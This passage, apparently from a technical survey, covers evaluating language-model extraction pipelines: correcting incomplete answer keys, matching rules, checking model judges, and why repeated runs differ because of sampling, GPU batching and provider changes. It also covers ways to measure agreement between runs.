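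In one case, the quote mentioned clinicians wanting more licences than "we" had, but didn't name the hospital or the product. The whole-page reading showed that "we" was Northwestern Medicine and the product was Abridge, and all five panel calls accepted the relation.

Duran and colleagues scored the pipeline on 61 products against two answer keys. For the page-level key, GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether the source page supported each of 6,428 proposed relations. Claude Opus 5 then re-checked every verdict and reversed 911 (14%). The other key was the marketplace's own list of 998 customers and integrations.

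| Key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-level key | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Marketplace's list | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The pipeline kept 803 relations that the marketplace's list lacked. According to the page-level key, 716 of these (89%) are stated on at least one page. Counting those 716 as correct would raise precision against the list from 0.34 to about 0.93. Some may still be out of date, because a page can name a customer that has since left.

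Recall measured against the page-level key can't show what the extraction step missed, because the key covers only relations that step proposed. Recall measured against the marketplace's list can, but the list also includes organizations that none of the collected pages mention.

The incomplete list also hid an improvement to the pipeline. In a separate test on 266 vendor pages, adding the whole-page reading raised F1 against reviewed verdicts from 0.51 to 0.87. F1 against the marketplace's list rose only from 0.578 to 0.585, because the list lacked most of the relations that the new step recovered. A developer with only the list would probably have dropped the step.

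The page-level key also has weaknesses. The first judge and the pipeline's model both come from OpenAI and may share blind spots. The second judge saw the first one's verdicts, which may have made it more likely to agree. It also saw only about 900 characters around each quote. Even with 6,000-character excerpts, the pipeline's panel rejected 391 correct relations that the whole-page reading had confirmed, mostly because the evidence was elsewhere on the page. One of the researchers read some of the verdicts, but the records do not show which ones, and nobody measured how often the verdicts matched a human's. The 14% reversal rate measures how often the second judge overruled the first, so it does not give the error rate of the finished key.

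### Identifiers that the annotators missed

Trained people working carefully can miss things too. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested language models on removing protected health information (PHI), details that could identify a patient. Three clinical annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 notes from Texas Children's Hospital. The models masked another 414 that the annotators had missed.

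An expert reviewed 49 of these in context and confirmed them all. The 49 covered 22 local terms, such as the abbreviation "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings. Marking those terms wherever they occurred in ten of the notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531.

The corrected key changed which prompt looked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The baseline prompt listed the identifiers named in US privacy rules. A second prompt added the hospital's own kinds of identifier, and a third also included a warning against masking too much. With the original key for all 100 notes, the baseline prompt had the highest F1, 0.918, and the third prompt had 0.893. With the corrected key for the ten notes, the third prompt had the highest F1, 0.907.

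The baseline prompt lost because its recall on those ten notes fell from 0.972 to 0.847, which implies that it had masked almost none of the 227 added identifiers. Adding missing items to an answer key can therefore raise a system's precision if the system found them, or lower its recall if it did not.

These results do not show how much recall would fall across all 100 notes. Palacios and colleagues chose the ten notes where the models and the key disagreed most. They added only terms that models had found, so the key still lacks identifiers that both the annotators and the models missed. The second and third prompts also had an advantage because the researchers wrote them after studying the baseline prompt's errors on the same notes.

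### How to audit a key

An audit estimates how many of the apparent errors are real and how many errors the key hides. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Standardize spelling and names, and run a reasoner if the items are axioms, so that people do not spend time on mismatches that software can settle.
2. Draw random samples from three groups: output items that the key lacks, output items that match the key, and key items that the output lacks.
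3. Mix the samples from all the systems and remove anything that shows where an item came from, including whether it was in the key.
4. Have two people judge each item separately against the source, using written rules. They can mark it as supported, supported at a different level of detail, unsupported or undecidable.
5. Measure their agreement before they discuss the differences.
6. Correct the key, rescore every system from its saved outputs, and report the original and corrected scores, each with strict and lenient matching.

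Checking only a system's apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it, even though those errors are the most likely place to find faults in the key. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of how to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, advises against the equivalent practice of retesting only the patients on whom two tests disagree, because it biases the results. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured how correcting a set of image labels changed both apparent errors and apparent successes. For one model, 26% of the answers previously marked wrong became right and 13% of those previously marked right became wrong, so its accuracy rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%.

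Hidden errors in an answer key matter most when scores are high. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimated that 10.5% of the labels in a document-classification benchmark are wrong. A model that scores 98.8% on it must be reproducing most of the wrong labels.

The samples give a corrected estimate of precision. Let P be the original precision, s the share of sampled false positives that are really correct, and e the share of sampled matches that are really wrong. Then:

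corrected precision = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)s

For Qwen in the study by Lin and colleagues, P is 0.421 and s is 0.205. They did not sample the matches, so their corrected figure of 0.54 assumes that e is zero. If 5% of the matches were wrong, the figure would be 0.52. Sample size also matters. If 20 of 100 sampled false positives prove correct, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 13% to 29%, so the corrected precision could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.59 even if e is zero.

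Hiding the origin of each item from annotators keeps them from favouring the key or a particular system. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrected two datasets of English sentences translated into logic, hid the tested models' outputs from its annotators for this reason. Blinding does not correct a biased choice of items. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a key using only questions that one system answered confidently but got wrong according to the key, and it acknowledges that the key's overall error rate is still unknown.

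An auditor who finds one error in an answer key often has reason to search for similar ones. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, describe a financial benchmark whose key includes certain items for some texts but omits them for equivalent texts. They say that every public benchmark they examined had many errors, but they give no error rates. Their company, Cleanlab, makes software for finding such errors.

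Checking a sample of outputs and key entries cannot reveal correct items that are missing from both. To estimate how many of these there are, someone has to annotate a few complete documents without seeing the key or any output.

Correcting the key can leave the ranking of systems mostly unchanged. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the rankings before and after correction had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Close comparisons are more likely to change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) rescored the saved predictions of two relation-extraction methods after replacing the DocRED key with its revision, Re-DocRED. It compared how much worse each method did on relations that span several sentences than on those within one. This gap was 0.031 larger for the first method with the old key, but 0.005 smaller with the new one, which is close to a tie. *SALUS*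 (2026) estimated that 37% of the key is wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. With that many errors, the ranking can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20.

### Strict and lenient matching

Even with a complete key, someone must decide whether "children aged 5–18" matches "children". Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, scored each output under three rules. Strict matching accepts only answers that mean the same as the key, so "USA" matches "United States". Medium matching also accepts answers with more detail than the key, and lenient matching accepts answers with less detail as well. The table shows average F1, in percent, for five models on 52 research articles. The last row instead gives the percentage of answers that were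 exactly right.

| Task | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study detail, such as the population | 53.4 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| Population with its sample size, location or both | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| Variables with their units, related variables, methods or effect sizes | 35.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 |
| Counts and averages of study details across articles | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

A single score would have hidden how much the relative difficulty of the two tasks depends on the matching rule. Linking a population to its sample size and location looks harder than extracting variables with their attributes under strict matching, but much easier under lenient matching. This is because most population failures were differences in detail, whereas more than half of the variable failures remained under every rule.

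Medium matching can miss fabricated details because the judge compares the output with the key, not the article. If the key lists "children" and the model adds an age range that isn't in the article, the answer can still pass. Extra details therefore need a separate check against the article.

Lenient scores on their own can make a system look better than it is. *From archive to resource* (2026), on extracting data from old study reports, counts partial matches as correct, so "Oral" is accepted when the answer key has "Oral Gavage" (delivery by a tube into the stomach). It also counts only empty fields as misses when calculating recall. A wrong value therefore lowers precision but not recall, and a system that guessed in every field would have perfect recall as long as one guess was right.

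### Checking a model judge

Matching by meaning takes many judgements, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Tan, D'Souza and Auer tested their judge on 100 pairs of outputs and key entries, 25 for each of its four verdicts: exact, too detailed, not detailed enough and no match. Two people labelled the same pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. They agreed on 93%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.906, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

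On the pairs where the two people agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. This is good agreement, but it excludes the seven pairs the people disagreed on, which were probably among the hardest. The sample also had equal numbers of each verdict, so 85% is not the judge's accuracy on the real mix of outputs. The test covers only the matching, not the answer key, which Tan, D'Souza and Auer had a single annotator produce.

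An overall agreement rate can hide errors that all go in one direction. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person labeled whether each of 300 generated texts gave the patient a particular diagnosis, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge gave 19 wrong positive verdicts and no wrong negative ones, so it was wrong on only 6% of the texts but on 37% of its 51 positive verdicts. If such a judge audits false positives, it will accept too many of them and make precision look higher than it is. A validation should therefore report errors separately for positive and negative verdicts.

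Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes. Agreement between models also varies with the question. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the two judges had a kappa of about 0.9 on whether a link was correct but only 0.39 to 0.45 on whether a relation was correct. A single judge can also be inconsistent. Duran and colleagues found the same customer testimonial on several partners' pages, each time under a different company's name. They asked a model whether each page showed that company using the product. The model's answer was yes for three pages and no for a fourth.

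### When people disagree

Some disagreements remain because the task has no single right answer. Sturm, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature*, used GPT-4o to find the names of cohorts, the groups of people that long-running studies follow. As a test, two people with the same instructions as the model read 199 abstracts and marked those that named at least one relevant cohort. One marked 30 abstracts and the other 45, with 26 in common. Treating one person's answers as the key for the other's gives an F1 of 0.693.

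| Comparison | Abstracts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second person against first | 199 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4o against first person | 199 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o against second person | 199 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o against both, where they agree | 176 | 0.870 |

The same model output scores 0.65, 0.82 or 0.87 depending on whose answers are used as the answer key. The highest score leaves out the 23 abstracts on which the people disagreed, so it measures performance on the clearer cases. None of the scores measures whether GPT-4o extracted the right names, because the task was only to decide whether an abstract contained any.

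GPT-4o agreed with the first person more closely than the second person did, so a system can score above the human agreement of 0.693. But because the two people's answers differ, a higher score may not mean that a system is more accurate. If one system scores 0.80 against the first person's key and another scores 0.85, the second system may only be closer to that person's reading of the instructions. Scoring both systems against each person separately would show whether the advantage depends on whose key is used.

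Disagreement between annotators does not always affect the score this much. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) scored citations extracted from court judgments against two answer keys. Precision was 74.3% with the key that included every citation either annotator marked, and 73.0% with the key that included only those both marked.

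## Why the same request gives different outputs

Even with a corrected answer key, a score describes only one run, and a second run may return different items. Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou (2026), in *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence*, describe a knowledge graph built from reports on how the drug company Sanofi developed a manufacturing process for a medicine. They ran the extraction twice on one document with identical settings and got 94 entities the first time and 91 the second. After they lowered the temperature from 0.2 to zero, two more runs gave 83 and 86. The entities' descriptions and links to source passages also varied.

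Two runs per setting are too few to show whether the lower temperature changed the number of entities, as Amirmoshiri and colleagues acknowledge, but they do show that temperature zero did not make the extraction repeatable. Temperature controls only one cause of variation, the random choice of words. Rounding, the grouping of requests on a server and changes by the provider can alter an output at any temperature.

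### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the steps. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

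The temperature T divides the scores inside the softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model in the earlier example has written "Student is a subclass of", and the only plausible next tokens are Person, with a score of 2, and Agent, with a score of 1.

| Temperature | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
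| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula does not work at temperature zero, so programs take the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, a pseudo-random number generator picks a token according to the probabilities. At temperature 1, about 27 runs in 100 would return Student under Agent. Two related settings restrict the choice. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p.

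A pseudo-random generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. People who run a model themselves can set the seed and repeat a draw exactly, if the probabilities are also the same. Amirmoshiri and colleagues could not do this because Bedrock, the Amazon service they used, did not let them set the seed.

### Rounding and batching

Computers usually store the numbers in these calculations in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows how this makes the order of additions matter:

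- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 10²⁰ uses up all the digits, so adding 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The second line subtracts the large numbers first, so the 0.1 remains. The rounding errors in a language model are far smaller, but each token's score depends on a very large number of additions.

According to a common explanation, the order varies because the many cores of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most models, finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the result was identical every time. The lab traces the variation to batching instead:

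1. To save time, a server processes each request in a batch with whatever other requests have arrived.
2. In a large batch, each core can do all the additions for its own part of the work. In a small batch some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines the partial results.
3. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, so rounding produces slightly different scores.
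4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can reverse their order.
5. The model then continues from a different text.

Other users' requests can affect an output through the size of the batch and, in some software, through their length, but no information passes from one user's request to another's. The server would repeat its outputs exactly if the same set of requests arrived again, but no user controls what other people send. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a widely used program for serving models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation.

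Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

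In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that one prompt gave different outputs on an Nvidia H100 GPU even when it was alone in its batch, so batching does not explain every case. The variation stopped when they switched off one component of Nvidia's software. In one of these runs, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead. These are neighbouring values in bfloat16, a number format commonly used to run models, so even the smallest rounding difference at that size can change the text.

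### Which tokens are at risk

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities vary between runs. They ran exam questions through four open models on four types of chip, in batches of 2 to 16, and repeated each setting 50 times with other questions filling the rest of the batch. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably (the abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9). The variation was larger in bigger batches but similar across models and chips.

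The scores varied by about the same amount everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. In a choice between two tokens, raising one score by 0.125 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.53, but moves 0.99 only to 0.991. Only a few tokens are therefore at risk of changing between runs. Fu and colleagues recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step, and about 90% of their probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, though most of those were already close to zero.

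At temperature zero, a shift in the probabilities changes a token only if the top two candidates are close enough to swap places. At higher temperatures, a shift can change the token even with a fixed seed, because the same random number may now correspond to a different token.

In an extraction, the tokens that complete a name are usually near certain. Runs are probably more likely to diverge at the start of a new item, where several names are plausible, and at the end of an item, where the model either continues the list or closes it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could show how likely an output is to change between runs, though they did not test this. Users of an open model could flag every item that involved a near-tie between tokens. This is harder with commercial services, which rarely provide token probabilities.

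### From one token to a different graph

One common notation states that every student is a person as SubClassOf(Student Person), with the narrower class first. Suppose the model gives Student and Person nearly equal probability for the first position, and rounding puts Person ahead. The model may continue with Agent, producing SubClassOf(Person Agent), which is a different but correct axiom. If it continues with Student, the axiom is reversed and means that every person is a student.

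One run may produce a closing bracket where another produces a comma, which ends the list early. This does the most damage when later requests depend on earlier answers, as in Hu and colleagues' layer-by-layer extraction from GPT-4.1. If one answer omits an entity that appears nowhere else, the program never queries the model about it, and the graph loses a whole branch. Amirmoshiri and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own system, which makes several model calls per document and then merges near-duplicates. An early difference could change what it merges later.

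In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each request. Typically, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first flip, but almost no tokens matched directly after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference between lists of triples, because two lists can contain the same triples in a different order.

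Short structured outputs can be much more stable. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests for function calls, which name a program function and the values to pass to it. Changing the batch changed the call for only two requests, about 1%. That rate may be tolerable for a single call, but the changes add up over an extraction with thousands of calls.

### Changes by the provider

A hosted model or the service around it can also change while the user's code stays the same. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, used to ignore one setting for how much reasoning a Claude model should do. On 22 June 2026 it began to apply the setting, so requests that included it could then produce different outputs.

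Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 November 2026 record another such change, a watermark in text from Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5. Text watermarks often work by influencing the choice between likely tokens, so this one may have changed some outputs even though the models' names stayed the same.

Upgrading to a new model can change settings that the user never specified. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that do not specify an effort level run at medium, whereas they ran at high on Opus 5. Providers also retire old models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Amirmoshiri and colleagues used, from its own service on 30 November 2026, although Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Bedrock.

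#### Models without a temperature setting

Users can no longer choose the temperature on many current models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the version of its programming interface (API) dated 21 October 2026, so a request that includes any of them returns an error. Earlier versions still allow these settings for older models, but return an error for any non-default value on Opus 4.7 and all later models. Users therefore cannot set temperature zero on Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, or any Fable or Mythos model. Of the models Anthropic still offers, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 accept temperature zero, and Opus 4.5 retires in January 2027.

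The same request can succeed through an intermediary. OpenRouter ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7 and, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for Sonnet 5. A researcher could therefore set the temperature to zero, get no error and report a setting that had no effect.

The loss is smaller than it may seem, because temperature zero never guaranteed repeatable outputs. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

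### Three ways to make outputs repeatable

Running every request alone would remove the effect of batching but waste most of a server's capacity. Three newer methods address the effect while still processing requests in batches.

**Batch-invariant kernels**, which Thinking Machines Lab used, add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. The lab timed an 8-billion-parameter model generating 1,000 short outputs. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved version.

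**Verified speculation**, the method in *LLM-42*, generates tokens normally, then checks them by recalculating them in fixed-size blocks so that the additions follow a fixed order. The system keeps the tokens that match, replaces the first one that does not, and continues from there. The check runs only on outputs for which users request it.

**Fixed batch geometry**, the method in *BlockLock*, uses standard kernels but always gives them batches of the same shape. The system pads each prompt to a set width and keeps the number of requests in the batch constant. The order of additions then stays the same even when the other requests change.

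| Method | Guarantee | Cost in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same output at any batch size | 24–36% fewer tokens per second, for all requests |
| Verified speculation | Same output at any batch size, for requests that ask for it | 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in 11 asked for it |
| Fixed batch geometry | Same output whatever the other requests contain, but only at one batch size | 0.5–0.8% more time than ordinary batching |

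The slowdowns come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison. The first row gives results from Gond and colleagues for the program SGLang, which uses batch-invariant kernels. In their test with 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable output, SGLang fell from 931 tokens per second to 415 because the slower kernels applied to the whole batch. Verified speculation reached 911 tokens per second. Its advantage shrinks as more requests need repeatable outputs, and in one test where all of them did, it was 6% slower than SGLang's repeatable mode.

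Fixed batch geometry has the lowest measured overhead but the narrowest guarantee. Changing the batch size can change the output, and operators must first switch off any component whose results vary even when the batch stays the same, such as the one Qi and colleagues found on the H100. All three methods also require the model, software and hardware to stay the same. The tests of the two newer methods used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

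### What a user can fix and record

Customers of a hosted service cannot install any of these methods themselves, and Didenko and colleagues note that such services offer no guarantee of repeatable outputs. But customers can control or record most other sources of variation:

- **Model:** the exact model ID, and which model actually answered. Anthropic has an option that sends refused requests to a different model.
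- **Settings:** the effort level and anything else that has a default. It is safer to state these explicitly than to rely on the default.
- **Route:** the provider, any intermediary, the API version and the version of the client library. The libraries that Anthropic released in October 2026 switch to the new API version by default.
- **Input:** the full prompt, including the schema, any passages that a search retrieved and any results from tools. If a search returns different passages the second time, the model has received a different request.
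- **Output:** the raw response and its time.

Saving the raw response is especially useful. In the Sanofi system, no step after extraction uses a language model, so the same saved extraction always produces the same graph. Anyone who needs to reproduce or audit such a graph can start from the saved response without calling the model again.

### Repeatable does not mean reliable

At temperature zero, deterministic software makes the model give the same answer every time, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose that, when placing Document, the model gives the wrong class Organisation a probability of 0.6 and a correct answer 0.4. With these settings, every run returns Organisation. With sampling at temperature 1, about four runs in ten return the correct answer, and the user can see from the disagreement that the item is doubtful.

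Repeatable outputs are still useful for finding bugs and for confirming that a software update has changed nothing. They are less helpful for comparing two prompts, because even a harmless change of wording slightly alters the token scores, so the model will pick a different token in some near-ties.

Setting the temperature to zero can also make a benchmark score less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, averaging many answers to each question gives scores close to these probabilities, with a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, a question scores 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which raises the variance to 1/4. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of the overall score would rise from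 2.9 to 5 percentage points.

Temperature 1 has an advantage only when the questions are repeated. With one answer per question, random variation in the answers adds 1/6 to the variance, and the total is again 1/4. Asking each question four times reduces the total to 1/8, while repeating the questions at temperature zero with deterministic software does not change the variance.

Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. If the probabilities of a correct answer range from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature zero, because the model then always correctly answers every question with a probability above 0.5. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and recommends averaging several answers to each question when the model has to write out its reasoning or its token probabilities are unavailable.

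## Repeating the extraction and measuring agreement

Users of hosted models can't make every output repeatable, but they can measure how much the outputs vary by running the same extraction several times and comparing the outputs as sets of items.

### Running the repeats

1. Use the same saved input and settings every time, including any passages that a search retrieved.
2. Start each run from scratch, with no earlier output in the prompt. Switch off any feature that stores responses and reuses them, since it would make the runs agree perfectly.
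3. Save every raw output, including malformed and unfinished ones.
4. Convert names, dates and identifiers to a standard form by the same rules in every run, then remove duplicates within each run.
5. Compare every pair of runs. Three runs give three pairs, and ten runs give 45.
6. Count how many runs contain each item.

If a pipeline makes several model calls, repeating the whole pipeline shows the variation that its users will see. Saving the output of one call and repeating only the next helps locate the cause.

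Automatic retries can hide failures. The pipeline in *From Judgments to Issues* extracts legal issues and citations from Italian tax judgments. Whenever the output was malformed (under 3% of cases) or broke the schema (under 5%), the pipeline sent the judgment back to the model until the output passed. The final outputs alone would therefore show no structural errors in any run.

Duplicates within a run also distort the comparison. When Giordano and Razniewski extracted triples about the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, one run listed five versions of Bernadette Rostenkowski-Wolowitz's name as separate entities. A run that used only one of them would appear to have missed four entities.

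### Measures for sets of items

Giordano and Razniewski illustrate their measures with two tiny runs. One returns Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and the other returns Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in output size | Standard deviation of the sizes, divided by their mean | 0.2 | Whether the runs contain the same items |
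| Jaccard similarity | Shared items, divided by items in either run | 0.25 | Whether a difference is only in the wording |
| F1 between runs | Twice the shared items, divided by the sum of the two sizes | 0.4 | The same as Jaccard |
| Average embedding similarity | Similarity of each item to its closest counterpart, averaged | 0.83 | Missing items, because any loosely related item earns partial credit |
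| Near matches | Share of items whose closest counterpart has a similarity of at least 0.95 | 83% | Differences between items with similar names |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Comparing embeddings matches "Marduk Temple" with "Temple of Marduk", so two of the three items in one run and both items in the other have a near match. The average of these two proportions is 0.83. The same two runs therefore score from 0.25 to 0.83, depending on how loosely the measure matches names.

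F1 between runs treats one run as the answer key for the other. Swapping the two runs exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. If the runs share I items and U items appear in either, their sizes add up to U + I. Since J = I/U, this gives:

F1 = 2I / (U + I) = 2J / (1 + J)

F1 contains the same information as Jaccard but is higher when agreement is partial. A Jaccard of 0.33 is an F1 of 0.50, so readers comparing two studies should first check which measure each used.

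Neither measure distinguishes an omission from a substitution. The runs {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 4} have a Jaccard index of 0.5, and so do {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, although one run only leaves items out in the first pair and each run has an item the other lacks in the second. Reporting the size of each run alongside the Jaccard index helps tell these cases apart.

When both outputs are empty, the formula divides zero by zero, so the score must be defined separately. Some researchers set it to 0, but when the correct output for a test input is an empty list, two empty outputs agree perfectly and should score 1.

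*TRIAGE* defines "extraction consistency" as the average Jaccard similarity over all pairs of runs. It also suggests a looser version that compares the subjects, relations and objects of two triples separately and averages the three similarities. Under this rule, (Net cash, has_value, SEK 27.1 bn) and (Net cash, has_value, SEK 27.5 bn) would score at least two thirds, because their subjects and relations match. Looser matching is useful for names but risky for numbers, dates and codes, where a small difference can make an item false.

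Summary figures can be stable even when many of the items they summarize contain errors. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn written solutions of logic puzzles into graphs of claims and inferences. A summary score of the graphs' structure varied by only 1.9% across six extraction models. But people who checked 200 of the extracted inferences found only 75.5% fully correct, under a strict standard that counted even one missing premise as an error.

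### Three runs with the same score

Suppose an answer key has eight items, numbered 1 to 8, and three runs return four items each.

| Run | Items returned | Precision | Recall | F1 against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

The three runs have identical scores and output sizes, so neither measure shows any variation. But each pair of runs shares only two of the six items that appear in either run, a Jaccard similarity of 0.333. Only item 1 appears in all three runs. Items 2, 3 and 5 appear in two runs, items 4, 6 and 7 in one, and item 8 in none.

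All the variation here comes from omissions, because every returned item is correct. Combining the three runs would give seven of the eight items and raise F1 to 0.933, while keeping only the item they all share would lower it to 0.222. If the items that appeared only once had been fabrications, combining the runs would have included them too. The Jaccard would be 0.333 in either case, so someone has to check a sample of the rare items before deciding whether to keep them.

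Low agreement does limit how accurate the runs can be. If two runs have a Jaccard similarity of J, the distance between them is 1 − J. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the two runs' distances from the key must add up to at least 1 − J. Their average Jaccard similarity with any key is therefore at most (1 + J)/2. In this example the limit is 0.667, equivalent to an F1 of 0.8.

High agreement between runs does not guarantee a minimum F1. If all three runs had returned the same four wrong items, the Jaccard similarity would be 1 and F1 would be 0.

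### Comparing nested records

A filled-in record often has fields inside other fields, and a value in the wrong place can be as harmful as a wrong value. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) gives the example of an address placed at the top level of a record instead of under the user it belongs to. Every key and value is correct, but the record no longer shows whose address it is.

Tree edit distance can detect such changes. It treats each record as a tree and finds the minimum-weight series of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. *Object Aligner* (2026) notes that the plain version does not account for the schema, the importance of each field or the similarity of two values.

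*STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to JSON as semantic tree edit distance (STED). STED compares field names and text by their embeddings, but numbers must match exactly. At each level of the tree, it finds the pairing of fields or list items with the lowest total cost, so their order doesn't matter. It then converts the cost to a similarity between 0 and 1. DeepDiff, a common tool for comparing JSON, can also ignore order, but it pairs list items greedily, so an early choice can leave later items with poor matches.

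The code page for Amazon Science's *STED and Consistency Scoring* compares two short records. Both contain the name John and the age 30, but one has "city: New York" and the other has "location: NYC". Their STED similarity is 0.865. Exact matching of whole fields would give a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, since the records share two of the four distinct fields.

Wang and colleagues tested the measures on altered versions of 75 JSON records. The rows for reworded and changed values show averages over versions with 10% to 100% of the content altered.

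| Change to the record | Plain tree edit distance | STED | DeepDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a tenth of the fields, keeping the meaning | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.947 |
| Rename every field, keeping the meaning | 0.759 | 0.856 | 0.913 |
| Reword values, keeping the meaning | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.805 |
| Change the meaning of values | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.799 |
| Flatten nested fields into one level | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.809 |
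| Group separate fields under a new one | 0.506 | 0.000 | 0.781 |

STED is very sensitive to changes in structure, which often break the software that reads the record. It is much less sensitive to false content. Changing what the values mean lowered the similarity by only 0.046 on average, less than harmlessly renaming a tenth of the fields did. Two runs could therefore have a STED similarity of 0.95 and still disagree about a diagnosis, so users should also compare the important values field by field.

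STED may also penalize missing items only lightly. Its formula weights the difference in length between two lists by only 0.1, and the paper doesn't make clear whether missing items lower the score in any other way. If they don't, a list that loses five of its ten items still scores 0.95.

To summarize many runs, Wang and colleagues first define consistency as the average similarity over all pairs. The formula they give for the final consistency score, however, uses only the spread of the similarities:

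score = (1 / (1 + 2s))²⁰

Here s is the standard deviation of the similarities, divided by the largest value it could have. If all the similarities are equal, s is zero and the score is 1, however low they are. The three Jaccard values of 0.333 from the earlier example would therefore count as perfect consistency. If two of three outputs were identical and the third had a similarity of 0.9 to both, the score would be 0.026. The plain average is 0.333 in the first case and 0.933 in the second, which is much closer to what a user needs to know.

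This problem makes the paper's comparison of six models hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, scored 0.999 for consistency of structure and 0.495 for consistency of content, but a score of 0.495 doesn't mean that about half the content matched.

### Ten extractions on each of three topics

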